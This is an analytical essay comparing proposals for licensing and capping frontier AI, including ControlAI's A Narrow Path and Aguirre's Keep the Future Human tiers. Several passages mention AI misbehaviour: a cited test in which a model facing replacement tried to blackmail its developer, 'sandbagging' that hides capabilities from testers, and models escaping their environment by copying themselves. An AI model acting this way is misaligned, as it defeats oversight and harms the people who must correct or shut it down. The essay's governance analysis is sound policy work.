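The last institution is a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies, which would jointly carry out frontier training runs. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs but the United States gets the most advanced capabilities first. Members might have to take part in the chip agreement. They would get access to the partnership's models either online or through "licensed entities", which would be companies or public agencies in each country that could hold a copy, adapt it and offer it to local users. The International AI Agency would monitor the licence holders to prevent copying and dangerous modifications. Belfield doesn't specify who would issue the licences.

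If the project went well, chip makers could sell their newest products to the partnership first, or even exclusively. Private companies would then have to join it or settle for smaller models. Even without a law against rival projects, the partnership would end up in much the same position as MAGIC. Belfield concedes that this would concentrate power, perhaps reducing four frontier projects to one, but argues that rising costs are concentrating it anyway.

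### A narrow binding core modelled on banking rules

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes a much narrower international regime. Many governments now want their own AI systems, data centres and rules, and some observers fear that this will make global agreement impossible. Stauffacher would limit binding international rules to a few extreme dangers that cross borders and let governments decide everything else themselves.

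The model for this division of oversight is the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Governments kept control of their own banking systems but agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. Those banks must hold extra capital, accept closer supervision and plan for their own collapse. Regulators identify them partly by size and partly by judging their complexity, their ties to other institutions and how easily others could replace them.

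Stauffacher describes three layers for AI. A binding treaty would cover loss of control over the most advanced systems and the use of AI to cause biological, cyber or military harm. The layer below would be voluntary technical cooperation, such as shared methods of testing models and common formats for reporting incidents, which AI safety institutes and existing standards bodies could organise. National governments would decide everything else, including rules on content, data and everyday use of AI.

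The binding layer would apply to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP and that have shown capability "well beyond the prior state of the art". Of the models with Epoch AI estimates given earlier, only Grok-3 and Grok 4 exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and none exceeds 10²⁷. Grok 4 might still fail the capability test, since assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models. By these estimates, the treaty would cover at most two of these models, and possibly none, depending on where negotiators set the threshold and who judged capability.

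Like a benchmark score, the capability condition also cannot be used to decide whether training may begin. And if one company made a dangerous breakthrough and a rival matched it a few months later, the treaty, read literally, would cover only the first model. The rival's model would be equally dangerous but not well beyond the state of the art.

Stauffacher's proposal would not require anyone to hold a licence. Stauffacher wants the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to review the threshold at fixed intervals, but does not say who would supervise developers above it. The banking comparison suggests that national regulators would. The paper also has no AI equivalent of banks' capital requirements, so a company above the threshold would not know what it had to do.

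Stauffacher is more specific about what other countries should get in return. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. These countries are unlikely to accept limits that seem to protect the countries already ahead. Stauffacher therefore proposes that the treaty come with help in adapting open models to local needs, money for shared regional computing centres, and support for freely available models such as Switzerland's Apertus. The nuclear treaty contained a similar promise to share peaceful technology, and many countries in the Global South think its sponsors failed to keep it. Stauffacher concludes that the help must come early and be funded.

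| Scheme | What needs a licence | Who grants it | What the international body does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Models above 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres above 1,000 chips | National regulator | Certifies states |
| Belfield, national regime | In time, training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the release of high-risk models | National regulator | Sets standards and monitors companies and data centres |
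| Belfield, allied partnership | Organisations that hold copies of its models | Not specified | Oversees the partnership and the licence holders |
| Stauffacher | Nothing | Nobody | Reviews the threshold |

### If a certified state regulates laxly

A government that wants its companies to win has a reason to pass a strict licensing law and then enforce it weakly. Its certificates would then mislead every country that relied on them. Existing international bodies have only partly solved this problem. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), the FATF, ICAO and IMO check that states adopt good regulations, but check enforcement only in some cases.

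Trager and colleagues would have the IAIO assess whether a state can enforce its law, and probably whether the law achieves its purpose. The FATF does this by rating countries on 11 outcomes, such as how well they counter the financing of terrorism. Other governments could run their own checks, as the FAA does alongside ICAO. They could also refuse to trade with a state until it let the IAIO, or a leading AI power, monitor its companies. Trager and colleagues accept that this last step would be controversial and could make the IAIO's certificate less valuable.

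A regulator's results are harder to judge in AI than in aviation, where poor oversight eventually leads to accidents. A careless AI regulator might license dangerous models for years before one caused serious harm, and until then its record would look as good as a careful regulator's.

The scheme's protection of trade secrets makes the problem worse. Trager and colleagues expect countries with leading AI companies to supervise those companies themselves, and describe national agencies as a "firewall" that limits what international officials learn. The IAIO would therefore know least about the leading companies. It would learn more about companies in small states that had hired it as their monitor, but few of those companies are likely to be training frontier models.

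Belfield's agency could catch some of what a lax regulator missed, because it would check chips and data centres itself. The Secure Chips Agreement would also deny chips to any "compute haven", a state that attracts AI companies with weak rules. But inspections would come late. The IAEA took 13 years from its founding to settle its model inspection agreement, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that there may not be decades to build institutions for AI. It adds that the IAEA depends on its members' consent and cannot enforce its rules alone, a limit that an AI agency would share.

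Denying chips would also do little to discipline the United States, whose companies design many of the most advanced ones. Belfield suggests that allies could gain some influence by threatening to take their chip factories, energy and researchers into their own project, but doubts they could carry out the threat while they depend on America for defence.

Stauffacher's proposal has no safeguard against lax enforcement. The Scientific Panel would review the threshold, but no institution would check how governments applied the treaty to their own companies or investigate one government's claim that another was ignoring it.

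## A Narrow Path (ControlAI, 2024): three licences and four prohibitions

National regulators also issue the licences in *A Narrow Path*, but ControlAI adds four prohibitions that bind every developer, licensed or not, whatever the size of the model. Wood (2024), in *The Narrow Path*, names Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, as the lead author. The plan assumes that AI could cause human extinction and proposes measures to prevent that for at least 20 years. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, count it among the few plans for a halt that are detailed enough to assess.

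### From national laws to an international system

*A Narrow Path* proposes three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. The licences and prohibitions belong to this phase. In Phase 1, Stability, governments would create international institutions so that the controls survive secret government or private projects and rivalry between states. In Phase 2, Flourishing, while superintelligence remains blocked, scientists would develop ways to measure intelligence and to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

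Licensing therefore starts before any international body exists to check it. The first countries to act would restrict their own companies while others carried on, and would have to hope Phase 1 followed quickly.

The plan's executive summary contains no compute figures, but ControlAI gives some in a later brief for lawmakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which also has American and British versions. The brief proposes that countries turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators that can issue three kinds of licence.

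| Licence | Who needs it | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning a large training run | 10²⁵ FLOP | Submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses an unacceptable one |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Track hardware and check who the customers are |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | None | Keep changes to the model within the safety rules |

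### What a developer needs to train a model

The training threshold is the same as the EU AI Act's, but a company would need permission to cross it. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI would have needed a licence for GPT-4 and Meta for Llama 3.1 405B. Alibaba would not have needed one for Qwen2.5-72B, which took 7.9×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the lower cap in *Taking control*, only MAGIC could have trained that model.

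The brief has no compute cap. A company could apply to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP or more, and the regulator could approve the application if the model broke none of the four prohibitions, which in effect replace a numerical limit.

ControlAI also requires less documentation from applicants than Miotti and Wasil did in 2023, when they wanted companies to supply affirmative evidence of safety. For a training licence, it asks for plans that match the commitments companies made voluntarily at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. A regulator could now reject an applicant whose plan didn't meet those commitments, which is a real change, but the brief gives no standard for deciding whether a plan meets them.

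The brief also doesn't explain how to count compute when a developer starts from an existing model. Suppose a company trains Qwen2.5-72B further with 3×10²⁴ FLOP. The original and further training total 1.09×10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold, but the company's own run is well below it. Dalrymple's rules would count the total. Under the brief, the company could argue that it needs no training licence. It would also need no application licence, since the original model was never licensed.

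### A low threshold for data centres

The compute licence covers much smaller facilities than the data-centre licence of Trager and colleagues, who suggested a threshold of 1,000 high-end chips. About 180 H100s perform 10¹⁷ operations per second at the speed implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, but about 100 would be enough at their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is higher than what they achieve in a real training run. The brief doesn't specify which speed the regulator should use.

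Setting the threshold this low makes it hard to evade the training licence. A data centre just under 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Spread over ten such sites, the run would still take almost four months, and the sites would have to exchange data constantly. The example figures of Trager and colleagues leave much more room for evasion.

The drawback is that the regulator would have to supervise many more facilities. Because the licence depends on the machines' speed and not their use, the operator of a scientific supercomputer would need one even if nobody ever trained an AI model on it. Licence holders would have to follow "know-your-customer" rules, named after the identity checks banks use to prevent money laundering. ControlAI wants these checks to stop customers from using large amounts of compute for unregulated AI development.

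*A Narrow Path* would have cloud providers or developers shut a model down in an emergency. One reader worried that they would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them money, and suggested giving the regulator the shutdown switch and letting companies sue for damages if it acted needlessly. The brief partly addresses this by letting its AI Safety Board order a shutdown, but a company would still have to carry out the order unless the chips had a remote off switch.

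### When approval is automatic

The application licence is for developers who build on a licensed model. A Narrow Path proposes automatic approval for applications that do not significantly increase the model's capabilities. A company that used GPT-4 to answer customer-service questions would presumably get its licence at once. A company that trained the model further to improve its ability to find software flaws would have to wait for a review.

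Many products fall between these cases. A developer might connect a model to a web browser, a calculator and a program that lets it run code, without changing its parameters. The model could then do much more. The AI Safety Board, which defines the thresholds and capabilities that matter for licensing, would decide whether that is a "significant" upgrade. A strict Board would have to review a very large number of small companies, while a lenient one would approve them automatically and might miss a combination of tools that made a safe model dangerous.

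ControlAI proposes no separate licence for releasing a model, whereas Belfield's scheme would eventually let the regulator review a model again after it is built. The original developer might need an application licence before offering its own model to the public, but ControlAI's brief does not make this clear, because it refers only to developers of applications "using a licensed model".

### Three licences, but not three levels of risk

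ControlAI calls this a "three-tiered licensing system", but each licence covers a different activity and none ranks above the others. A developer doesn't move from one to the next as its models become more powerful, and a single model can require all three. Suppose a company trains a model with 5×10²⁵ FLOP on rented chips, and a software firm adapts the model to draft contracts. The company needs a training licence, the cloud provider needs a compute licence and the software firm needs an application licence.

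If tiers are classes of training run, as in the 2023 drafts, the brief has two, divided at 10²⁵ FLOP. Only runs above that threshold need a training licence, but the prohibitions apply to both tiers.

### What nobody may build

The first prohibition is on superintelligence. In the brief's words, AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". This is more permissive than the treaty Miotti drafted with Wasil in 2023, which also banned AI that equals humans on a wide variety of intellectual tasks.

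A regulator would need a way to tell when a model had crossed the threshold. The brief mentions "general intelligence benchmarks" without naming any. Current models beat most people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, so the result would depend heavily on which tasks the regulator chose and how it weighted them. *A Narrow Path* leaves the science of measuring intelligence to Phase 2, years after regulators would have to start enforcing the ban. A regulator considering a licence for a very large run would also have to guess how capable the model would be.

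ControlAI's second prohibition would forbid developing or deploying "unbounded" AI, which means systems without a safety case. This applies below the compute thresholds too, so a developer with a small model would need a safety case but no training licence. The safety case need not be a heavy burden. For a program that sorts photographs, it might be enough to point out that the program has no dangerous capabilities. But the brief doesn't explain who would read the safety cases of developers who never apply for a licence.

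For large models, this rule matters more than the licence. An applicant could submit a good shutdown plan and still break the law by training a model it couldn't show to be safe. Experts don't yet know how to show this, which is also a problem for *Taking control*, so a strict regulator might have to refuse every frontier model.

The third prohibition bars AI systems from escaping the environment in which they are supposed to run. A model that could copy itself to an outside server would be illegal. The rule also covers access that the developer has allowed, if the regulator considers its extent unsafe by design. This matters for AI agents, which browse the web, send messages and operate other software on a user's behalf. The regulator would probably allow an agent that can look up train times, but might not allow one with unrestricted access to a company's network. It would have to decide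 case by case, and developers would find its decisions hard to predict.

Barnett and colleagues at MIRI have rated how ready the tools for enforcing such a plan are. They see no technological obstacle to setting compute thresholds or tracking chip shipments, which are the basis of the licences. Defining measurable capability thresholds would take significant effort, as would defining and banning dangerous lines of research into algorithms. The plan would also use monitoring features built into chips, which still lack a working prototype. They call these ratings preliminary, but the pattern is plausible. Regulators could start issuing licences fairly soon, but the prohibitions depend on measurements and judgements that nobody has worked out.

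### AI that improves AI

The fourth prohibition, the most contested, is meant to prevent a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems faster than people can follow. The full plan would stop AI from playing a major role in improving AI but allow minor help. For example, a programmer could let a coding assistant correct typos or write a trivial function, but a language model could not train itself by adjusting its own parameters.

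One critic doubted that regulators could separate major help from minor. Many programmers have an AI assistant write a first version of a function and then edit it. They could have written it themselves more slowly, so it is unclear how much time the assistant can save before its help counts as major. AI companies would press for the loosest reading because the rule restricts their main activity, research. The critic concluded that the ban would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful, and preferred a plan built on the other three prohibitions.

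ControlAI replied in the comments under *A Narrow Path* that the ban applies only to "found systems", which are AI systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. A spreadsheet formula or a chess program made of hand-written rules is not a found system, so people could still use such software to build AI. According to ControlAI, this leaves most harmless software alone and limits the ban to a very small share of AI activity.

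Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT is a found system, because its behaviour comes from parameters that a computer adjusted during training. The same is true of almost every useful AI product today. The objection seems right. The definition exempts ordinary software, which was not what worried the critics, but it does little to help a developer who uses one language model to write training examples for another or to grade its answers. Both are common ways of building models.

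The rule is broader still in the brief, where ControlAI writes that no AI should help to build or upgrade another, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The word "particularly" extends the ban beyond found systems, though they remain its main target. The brief also omits the exception for minor help, so a company that relied on it alone would have to assume that letting a coding assistant work on its training software was illegal.

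One argument for a strict rule is that a fixed compute threshold would soon lose much of its value if AI began to speed up AI research sharply. One reader thought this was the plan's main weakness, since inspectors who watch large data centres won't see a better algorithm being invented. The ban is the only part of the brief aimed directly at that problem, but to enforce it a regulator would have to know how researchers write their code, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

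### Penalties and the people who impose them

A developer that breaks a prohibition could lose its licences, and the regulator could delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. The full plan would also let regulators stop a training run or a whole project, revoke a licence permanently and dismiss the team responsible. In extreme cases they could dissolve the company and auction its assets.

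ControlAI's brief sets penalties for violating the prohibitions, but none for a company that trains a harmless model above 10²⁵ FLOP without applying for a licence. The AI Safety Board could presumably order the company to shut the model down, but a law based on the brief would have to specify this.

The Board would set the thresholds and could order shutdowns. A Scientific Advisory Group would inform it about new capabilities, risks and safety measures. For the United States, ControlAI proposes a panel of commissioners modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission. The President would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them. Their terms would be staggered, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. ControlAI's British version has the same application licence and prohibitions, which shows that the group expects one set of rules to work under different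 national institutions.

### GUARD and the end of private frontier development

The international phase includes a joint laboratory called GUARD, which builds on Miotti's earlier idea for MAGIC. In a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre describes the plan as sending all frontier AI development through a single international entity, with strong international institutions to oversee it. He would support this, but thinks it needs even more political will and coordination than a scheme of graduated restrictions.

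The brief proposes national law and has no counterpart to GUARD, so a private company that met the conditions could train the most powerful model in the world. If Aguirre's description is right, that permission would be temporary. A company might train a frontier model under a national licence in Phase 0 and have to leave such work to GUARD in Phase 1. Passing the brief's proposals would not commit lawmakers to Phase 1, and companies that had invested in licensed models would have a strong reason to oppose it.

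One reader suggested making GUARD more attractive to industry by letting it sell shares and charge for access to its models. This might persuade some companies to support it, but it would also give the laboratory's owners a reason to want faster progress. Removing that pressure is one of the main reasons for having a single laboratory.

### The red-teaming sprint of June 2025

In June 2025 ControlAI and the research organisation Apart Research held a short red-teaming competition, in which participants looked for weaknesses in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* contains a summary of one entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who examined all six policies of Phase 0.

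Giftson found some definitions vague and the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. Giftson also thought that the licensing framework was inequitable, that the plan was unprepared for rare, extreme events, and that states needed more incentives to sign the treaty. A reviewer agreed about the incentives and warned of "sandbagging", in which a model, or the company testing it, hides what the model can do. Sandbagging would be a particular problem for the ban on superintelligence, because a regulator could enforce the ban only by testing models.

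As remedies, Giftson proposed oversight starting with chip manufacturing and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. Giftson conceded that even these changes would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. They are also stricter than ControlAI's proposals, so persuading states to sign would be even harder.

### Independent regulators in China

Another participant doubted that China could provide the regulators Phase 0 calls for, with adequate independence from political decision-making. Chinese regulators answer to the central government and also face pressure from local officials and favoured companies. The participant imagined a regulator that signs up in good faith, then overlooks an under-reported training run, then accepts a rigged test, until a company is close to superintelligence and the regulator either doesn't know or is helping.

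The staggered terms and limits on each party's seats in ControlAI's American brief protect a regulator only where parties compete for power and a legislature can reject the leader's nominee. China meets neither condition, so it would need a different design.

The participant suggested relying on competence and outside checks instead. China's civil nuclear regulators are part of ministries led by the Communist Party, yet they work with IAEA inspectors and have a good safety record by most accounts. An AI treaty could rely on the same combination. This is probably the critique's most useful proposal, but it would bring international inspectors into a phase of the plan meant for national action.

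Even a competent national regulator would depend on local governments, which might protect a successful AI company because it brings growth and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to shield local industry. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. The compute licence would be vulnerable to the same problem because it covers so many data centres, most of them far from the capital and important to the local economy.

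Companies might also evade the rules on their own. In the participant's example, a laboratory uses chips bought through unofficial channels to train several parts of a model separately, each below the licensing threshold. It passes a basic audit, then merges the parts into a much more capable system. It is uncertain whether merging would work that well, but the brief's figures would allow an attempt, since a data centre just below 10¹⁷ FLOP/s could train a 10²⁴ FLOP part in about four months without any licence.

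The participant expected the greatest difficulty to come from national governments. China has more reason to keep to a treaty while it needs foreign chips than it will once it can make enough of its own. The United States, which already leads, has less to lose by leaving. Only Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* deals with states that break their word, and the participant wanted states to have incentives to stay in the treaty from the start, such as access to advanced chips, senior roles in GUARD and a share in the profits of any safe and highly capable AI. The participant allowed that the United States and its leading AI companies may be a bigger obstacle than China.

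Two of the plan's authors, Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, commented on a draft of this critique. ControlAI doesn't appear to have published a reply to the sprint's findings or a revised edition of the plan.

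## Keep the Future Human (Aguirre, 2025): five tiers by autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, would regulate AI systems according to how autonomous, general and intelligent they are. ControlAI's brief instead ties licences to what a company does. Under Aguirre's proposal, a developer could build a system weak in all three traits without telling anyone, but would need a government's approval before training a system strong in all three. A cap on compute would apply in addition to these tiers.

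Aguirre published the scheme in March 2025 as part of *Keep the Future Human*. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), an earlier version of the essay, called for hard limits on the compute used to train a neural network and on how fast the network runs.

### Why the combination is dangerous

Aguirre considers AI with only one of the three traits fairly easy to manage. An auction-bidding program acts alone but can only bid. A small language model can talk about anything, but it isn't very capable and takes no action. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, plays only Go. Systems with two traits are more useful and carry more risk. Only humans currently combine all three at a high level, and Aguirre suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" to draw attention to the combination.

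Generality, intelligence and autonomy each remove a different safeguard. The builders of a narrow system, such as one that plays a game, know what kind of thing it will do, even if they can't predict its next move. The builders of a general system don't have that assurance. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, for example, and it picked up abilities that OpenAI neither intended nor predicted. As a system becomes more intelligent, people find it harder to judge its plans. When a system acts autonomously, nobody checks each step.

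Aguirre worries most about autonomy. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), he explains that a chatbot has to keep asking its user for instructions, so it works at the user's speed. An autonomous system could run 50 times faster than a person, or 50 copies could work in parallel, and no human could keep up. The host, Spencer Greenberg, imagines connecting a language model to his email and bank account, telling it to make money, and going to sleep. By morning it might have done 20,000 things, and he would struggle to tell whether he approved of them.

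Greenberg also raised the objection that more powerful models might be easier to control because they would be better at anticipating what people want. Aguirre agreed that they understand people better, but replied that they don't necessarily care. He cited a test in which one of Anthropic's models, told that a newer system would replace it, tried to blackmail the developer. A single test can't show that control gets harder as models improve. Aguirre also claimed that evaluators see more of this behaviour in stronger models, which would be better evidence if true.

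Companies have a strong reason to build systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that companies stand to gain more from replacing workers than from selling them tools. A firm might pay $20,000 for a system that does the job of a software engineer who earns $150,000 or more. He therefore doesn't expect the market to steer developers towards safer designs, and wants regulation and liability to do it.

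### When a trait counts as strong

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* contain a test for each trait, with examples on both sides of the line.

| Trait | The system is strong if it | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | can perform many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or developers can easily make it do so | Self-driving cars, robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
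| Generality | has a wide scope, does tasks it was not specifically trained for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
| Intelligence | matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play several board and video games, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model.

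Keep the Future Human counts a chatbot as autonomous if a customer could easily turn it into an agent. Without that rule, a developer could avoid the strictest duties by releasing a model without tools and leaving others to add them.

### The five risk tiers

The number of strong traits determines a system's tier, except at the top, where compute does.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
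|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use; national authorities approve it wherever people can use the model |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Developer registers with its national authority | Safety case keeping the risk of major harm below authorised levels, plus independent audits; national authorities approve them wherever people can use the model |
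| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Developer's national authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that risk stays below authorised levels, plus required features such as controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP of training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s of inference | Prohibited | Prohibited |

National authorities run RT-1 to RT-3. Before training, a developer deals only with the country that has jurisdiction over it. Before releasing an RT-2 model, the developer needs approval from every country where the model will be available, so a company with users in 40 countries could need 40 approvals unless governments agreed to recognise each other's decisions. The table lists no authority for the release of RT-3 systems. National regulators would presumably decide, although the policy chapter, *How to not build AGI*, suggests that international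 agencies might review safety cases.

Only lifting the cap requires international agreement, so no government could license an RT-4 system by itself. In the table, the trigger for RT-4 is any model that "also" exceeds one of the limits, which could mean that the cap covers only systems already in RT-3. But the policy chapter clearly applies the cap to every AI model, so even a narrow weather model above 10²⁷ FLOP would be illegal.

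The tiers don't prohibit "full" AGI, although Aguirre presents the whole package as a prohibition on it. By full AGI he means AI that does essentially all human intellectual work at least as well as the best experts. Such a system would fall into RT-3 if it stayed under the cap, and a developer could build it with a national regulator's approval if it could meet that tier's requirements. Aguirre seems to expect those requirements to stop anyone from releasing a full AGI until they can make it safe.

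Two notes in the chapter adjust the tiers. An AI expert in virology should probably go in a higher tier, even if it is narrow and passive, because of what people could do with it. Models with open weights, which anyone can download, get no exemption, and regulators should assume that users will remove any safeguards they can. It is hard to see how an open-weight model could have a kill switch that nobody can remove, so the scheme would probably end the open release of RT-3 systems.

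### A game player, GPT-4 and an agent

Aguirre uses MuZero as an example of generality and of intelligence, but not of autonomy. It makes long sequences of moves without help, but moves in a game are hardly complex real-world actions. That puts it in RT-2, so its developer would have to register before training and pass independent audits before release. AlphaGo, which Aguirre treats as narrow, would be in RT-1.

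GPT-4 is strong only in generality, so it is also in RT-1. This places a program that plays games in a higher tier than a model that millions of people use for tasks from homework to programming. The rule on reporting compute partly offsets this, because Aguirre would have developers register any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, including GPT-4's, even though RT-1 requires nothing before training.

Suppose a company builds an agent in 2026 on one of the leading language models. The agent writes and tests software for hours without anyone checking its work, and can do legal research or data analysis the same way. It is autonomous because it works unsupervised, and general because it can handle such different tasks. On intelligence, Aguirre already counted o3 as strong in early 2025, and he suggests elsewhere in the essay that o3 with the right tools might work at expert level in mathematics,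 programming and some hard sciences. The agent therefore appears to belong in RT-3.

So does the underlying model, because the company made it autonomous by adding software around it. If most leading models can be turned into agents like this one, their developers would need government approval before training the next version.

### Where the boundaries blur

The tiers treat each trait as present or absent, but Aguirre describes autonomy as a spectrum and his categories of AI as points on a continuum. He also accepts that there is no single "human level" of ability, yet his test for intelligence depends on whether a system matches human experts across "a broad range of tasks". A regulator could place a model that equals experts in mathematics and programming but not in law or medicine in either RT-2 or RT-3, depending on how they read that phrase.

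GPT-4's classification depends heavily on the word "easily" in the autonomy test. Aguirre's survey of AI capabilities notes that developers can turn language models into agents with "wrappers", programs that feed a model's answers back to it and carry out the actions it chooses. Developers could do this with GPT-4. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Aguirre called GPT "in between" a passive tool and an agent, because it will try to act if someone connects it to other software but isn't very good at complex actions. So it counts as passive mainly because it makes too many mistakes.

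A model can become more autonomous simply by becoming more accurate. Aguirre gives the arithmetic in a footnote. If a task has 20 steps and a single error ruins it, a system needs to get each step right about 97% of the time to succeed in half its attempts. At 90% per step it would succeed 12% of the time, and at 99% it would succeed 82% of the time. A developer who worked only on reducing errors could therefore end up with a model that usually completes long tasks it used to fail.

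Aguirre acknowledges that pushing any one trait very hard tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests that developers could try training "myopic" systems with a deliberately weak ability to plan, or "oracles" that avoid answering questions about what to do. He also recommends building larger systems out of several simpler components, some of them ordinary software, so that people can monitor how the parts work together.

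If these methods don't work, few language models would fall in RT-2, the registration tier. A general model below expert level would be in RT-1, where the tier table gives its developer no duties. Once the model reached expert level, a wrapper would probably be enough to make it autonomous. It would then move straight to RT-3, where its developer would need advance approval.

RT-2 and RT-3 also impose duties before training, so a regulator would have to guess the model's traits, as it would under ControlAI's ban on superintelligence. Aguirre stresses that general models acquire abilities their developers don't foresee, so a company could register a run as RT-2 in good faith and end up with an RT-3 system. The appendix has no rule for this case. The regulator could refuse permission to release the model, but by then it would exist, and someone could steal it. In a footnote, Aguirre calls it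 "a dangerous road" to develop systems first and decide afterwards whether they are unsafe.

### How to count compute

Aguirre bases the prohibition at the top on compute rather than the three traits because he wants it to be as unambiguous as possible. He told Clearer Thinking that a compute cap is crude and works best as a backstop, with safety standards and liability as the main controls. The cap's advantage is that governments can negotiate over it without arguing about definitions.

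Developers would report the compute used to train and operate every model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At first they would submit documented estimates every quarter. Later they would attach the totals, with cryptographic proof, to each of the model's outputs. Aguirre estimates that about 1,000 H100s reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is ten times the speed at which ControlAI would require a licence for a data centre.

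Aguirre counts compute by tracing what he calls a causal graph. The graph for an AI model's answer contains every computation that could have changed the answer by giving a different result. This includes producing the answer, training and fine-tuning the model, and preparing the data. If another AI model generated some of the data, that model's training counts too, and so on backwards. The tracing stops where a human has significantly changed the material. In doubtful cases he assumes a connection, so a developer needs a clear reason to leave something out.

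For example, suppose a company distils Llama 3.1 405B by spending 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model on its outputs. Llama took 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the company would have to report a total of 3.9×10²⁵, even though its own run was far below the reporting threshold. Dalrymple's method gives the same total, but it traces compute back to September 2021, whereas Aguirre's stops where a person has significantly changed the material. Under Aguirre's method, developers could therefore use recent material without counting the compute behind it, but they would have to show that a person had changed it significantly, which would be difficult for billions of web pages.

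If a company trains several models and its staff discard all but one, the rule also exempts the discarded runs. They would presumably count if a program made the selection.

Models that are each under the compute cap can exceed it when used together. The limit in the policy chapter applies to all the compute behind an output, so if an agent combined the work of three separately trained models, each with 4×10²⁶ FLOP behind it, the total would be 1.2×10²⁷ FLOP and the agent's answers would be illegal.

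No model had reached 10²⁷ FLOP when Aguirre wrote. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released later in 2025, used half that amount. A cluster running at the speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would need roughly 100,000 to 180,000 H100s and would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in just under four months.

The speed limit matters because a model can do more by running faster or in more copies. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3×10¹⁵ FLOP/s to keep pace with human thought. The limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would therefore allow a system to run roughly 30,000 copies of GPT-4 at that pace. It would be much tighter for reasoning models. Aguirre thinks o3 probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question of a puzzle test called ARC-AGI, which people answer in 10 to 100 seconds. To match their speed, it would have had to run at about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the full limit.

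It is less clear how the limit applies to a popular chatbot. Aguirre defines speed as the compute behind each new output divided by the time since the last one, which would be modest for any single conversation. But he approximates this as the speed of the whole cluster that runs the model. A company that served unconnected users from 200,000 H100s could therefore exceed the limit under the approximation while being far below it under the definition. Elsewhere he says the limit applies to a system of connected networks, which suggests that separate conversations shouldn't be added together.

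Aguirre expects the compute figures to become outdated. He cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could match what 10²⁷ FLOP achieves today after about two and a half years. He also admits that a cap would probably have to be quite low to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society, and the proposed cap is mainly a defence against superintelligence.

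### From an American pause to an international agency

Keep the Future Human gives one example of how governments could introduce the cap, in four steps:

1. **Pause.** The US government asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. American officials urge other countries to do the same, and indicate that the pause may end if they refuse.
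2. **American oversight.** Within about a year, companies register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip makers add controls so that any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.
3. **International oversight.** The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips agree to create an agency like the IAEA. Members impose the same chip controls at home and restrict exports to countries that stay out.
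4. **Verification.** Chips report their use directly to the agency. The agency and its members agree on limits, which become law in each country, and can later lower or raise them.

The governor in the second step would in effect be a licensing authority built into the hardware, able to grant a fixed amount of computation at a time. By default the governor would be the company that sold the chips, but Aguirre notes that the chips could require signatures from several parties, so that no single government or company could authorise a run. He believes current chips have the hardware for a first version, which is more optimistic than Barnett and colleagues' assessment.

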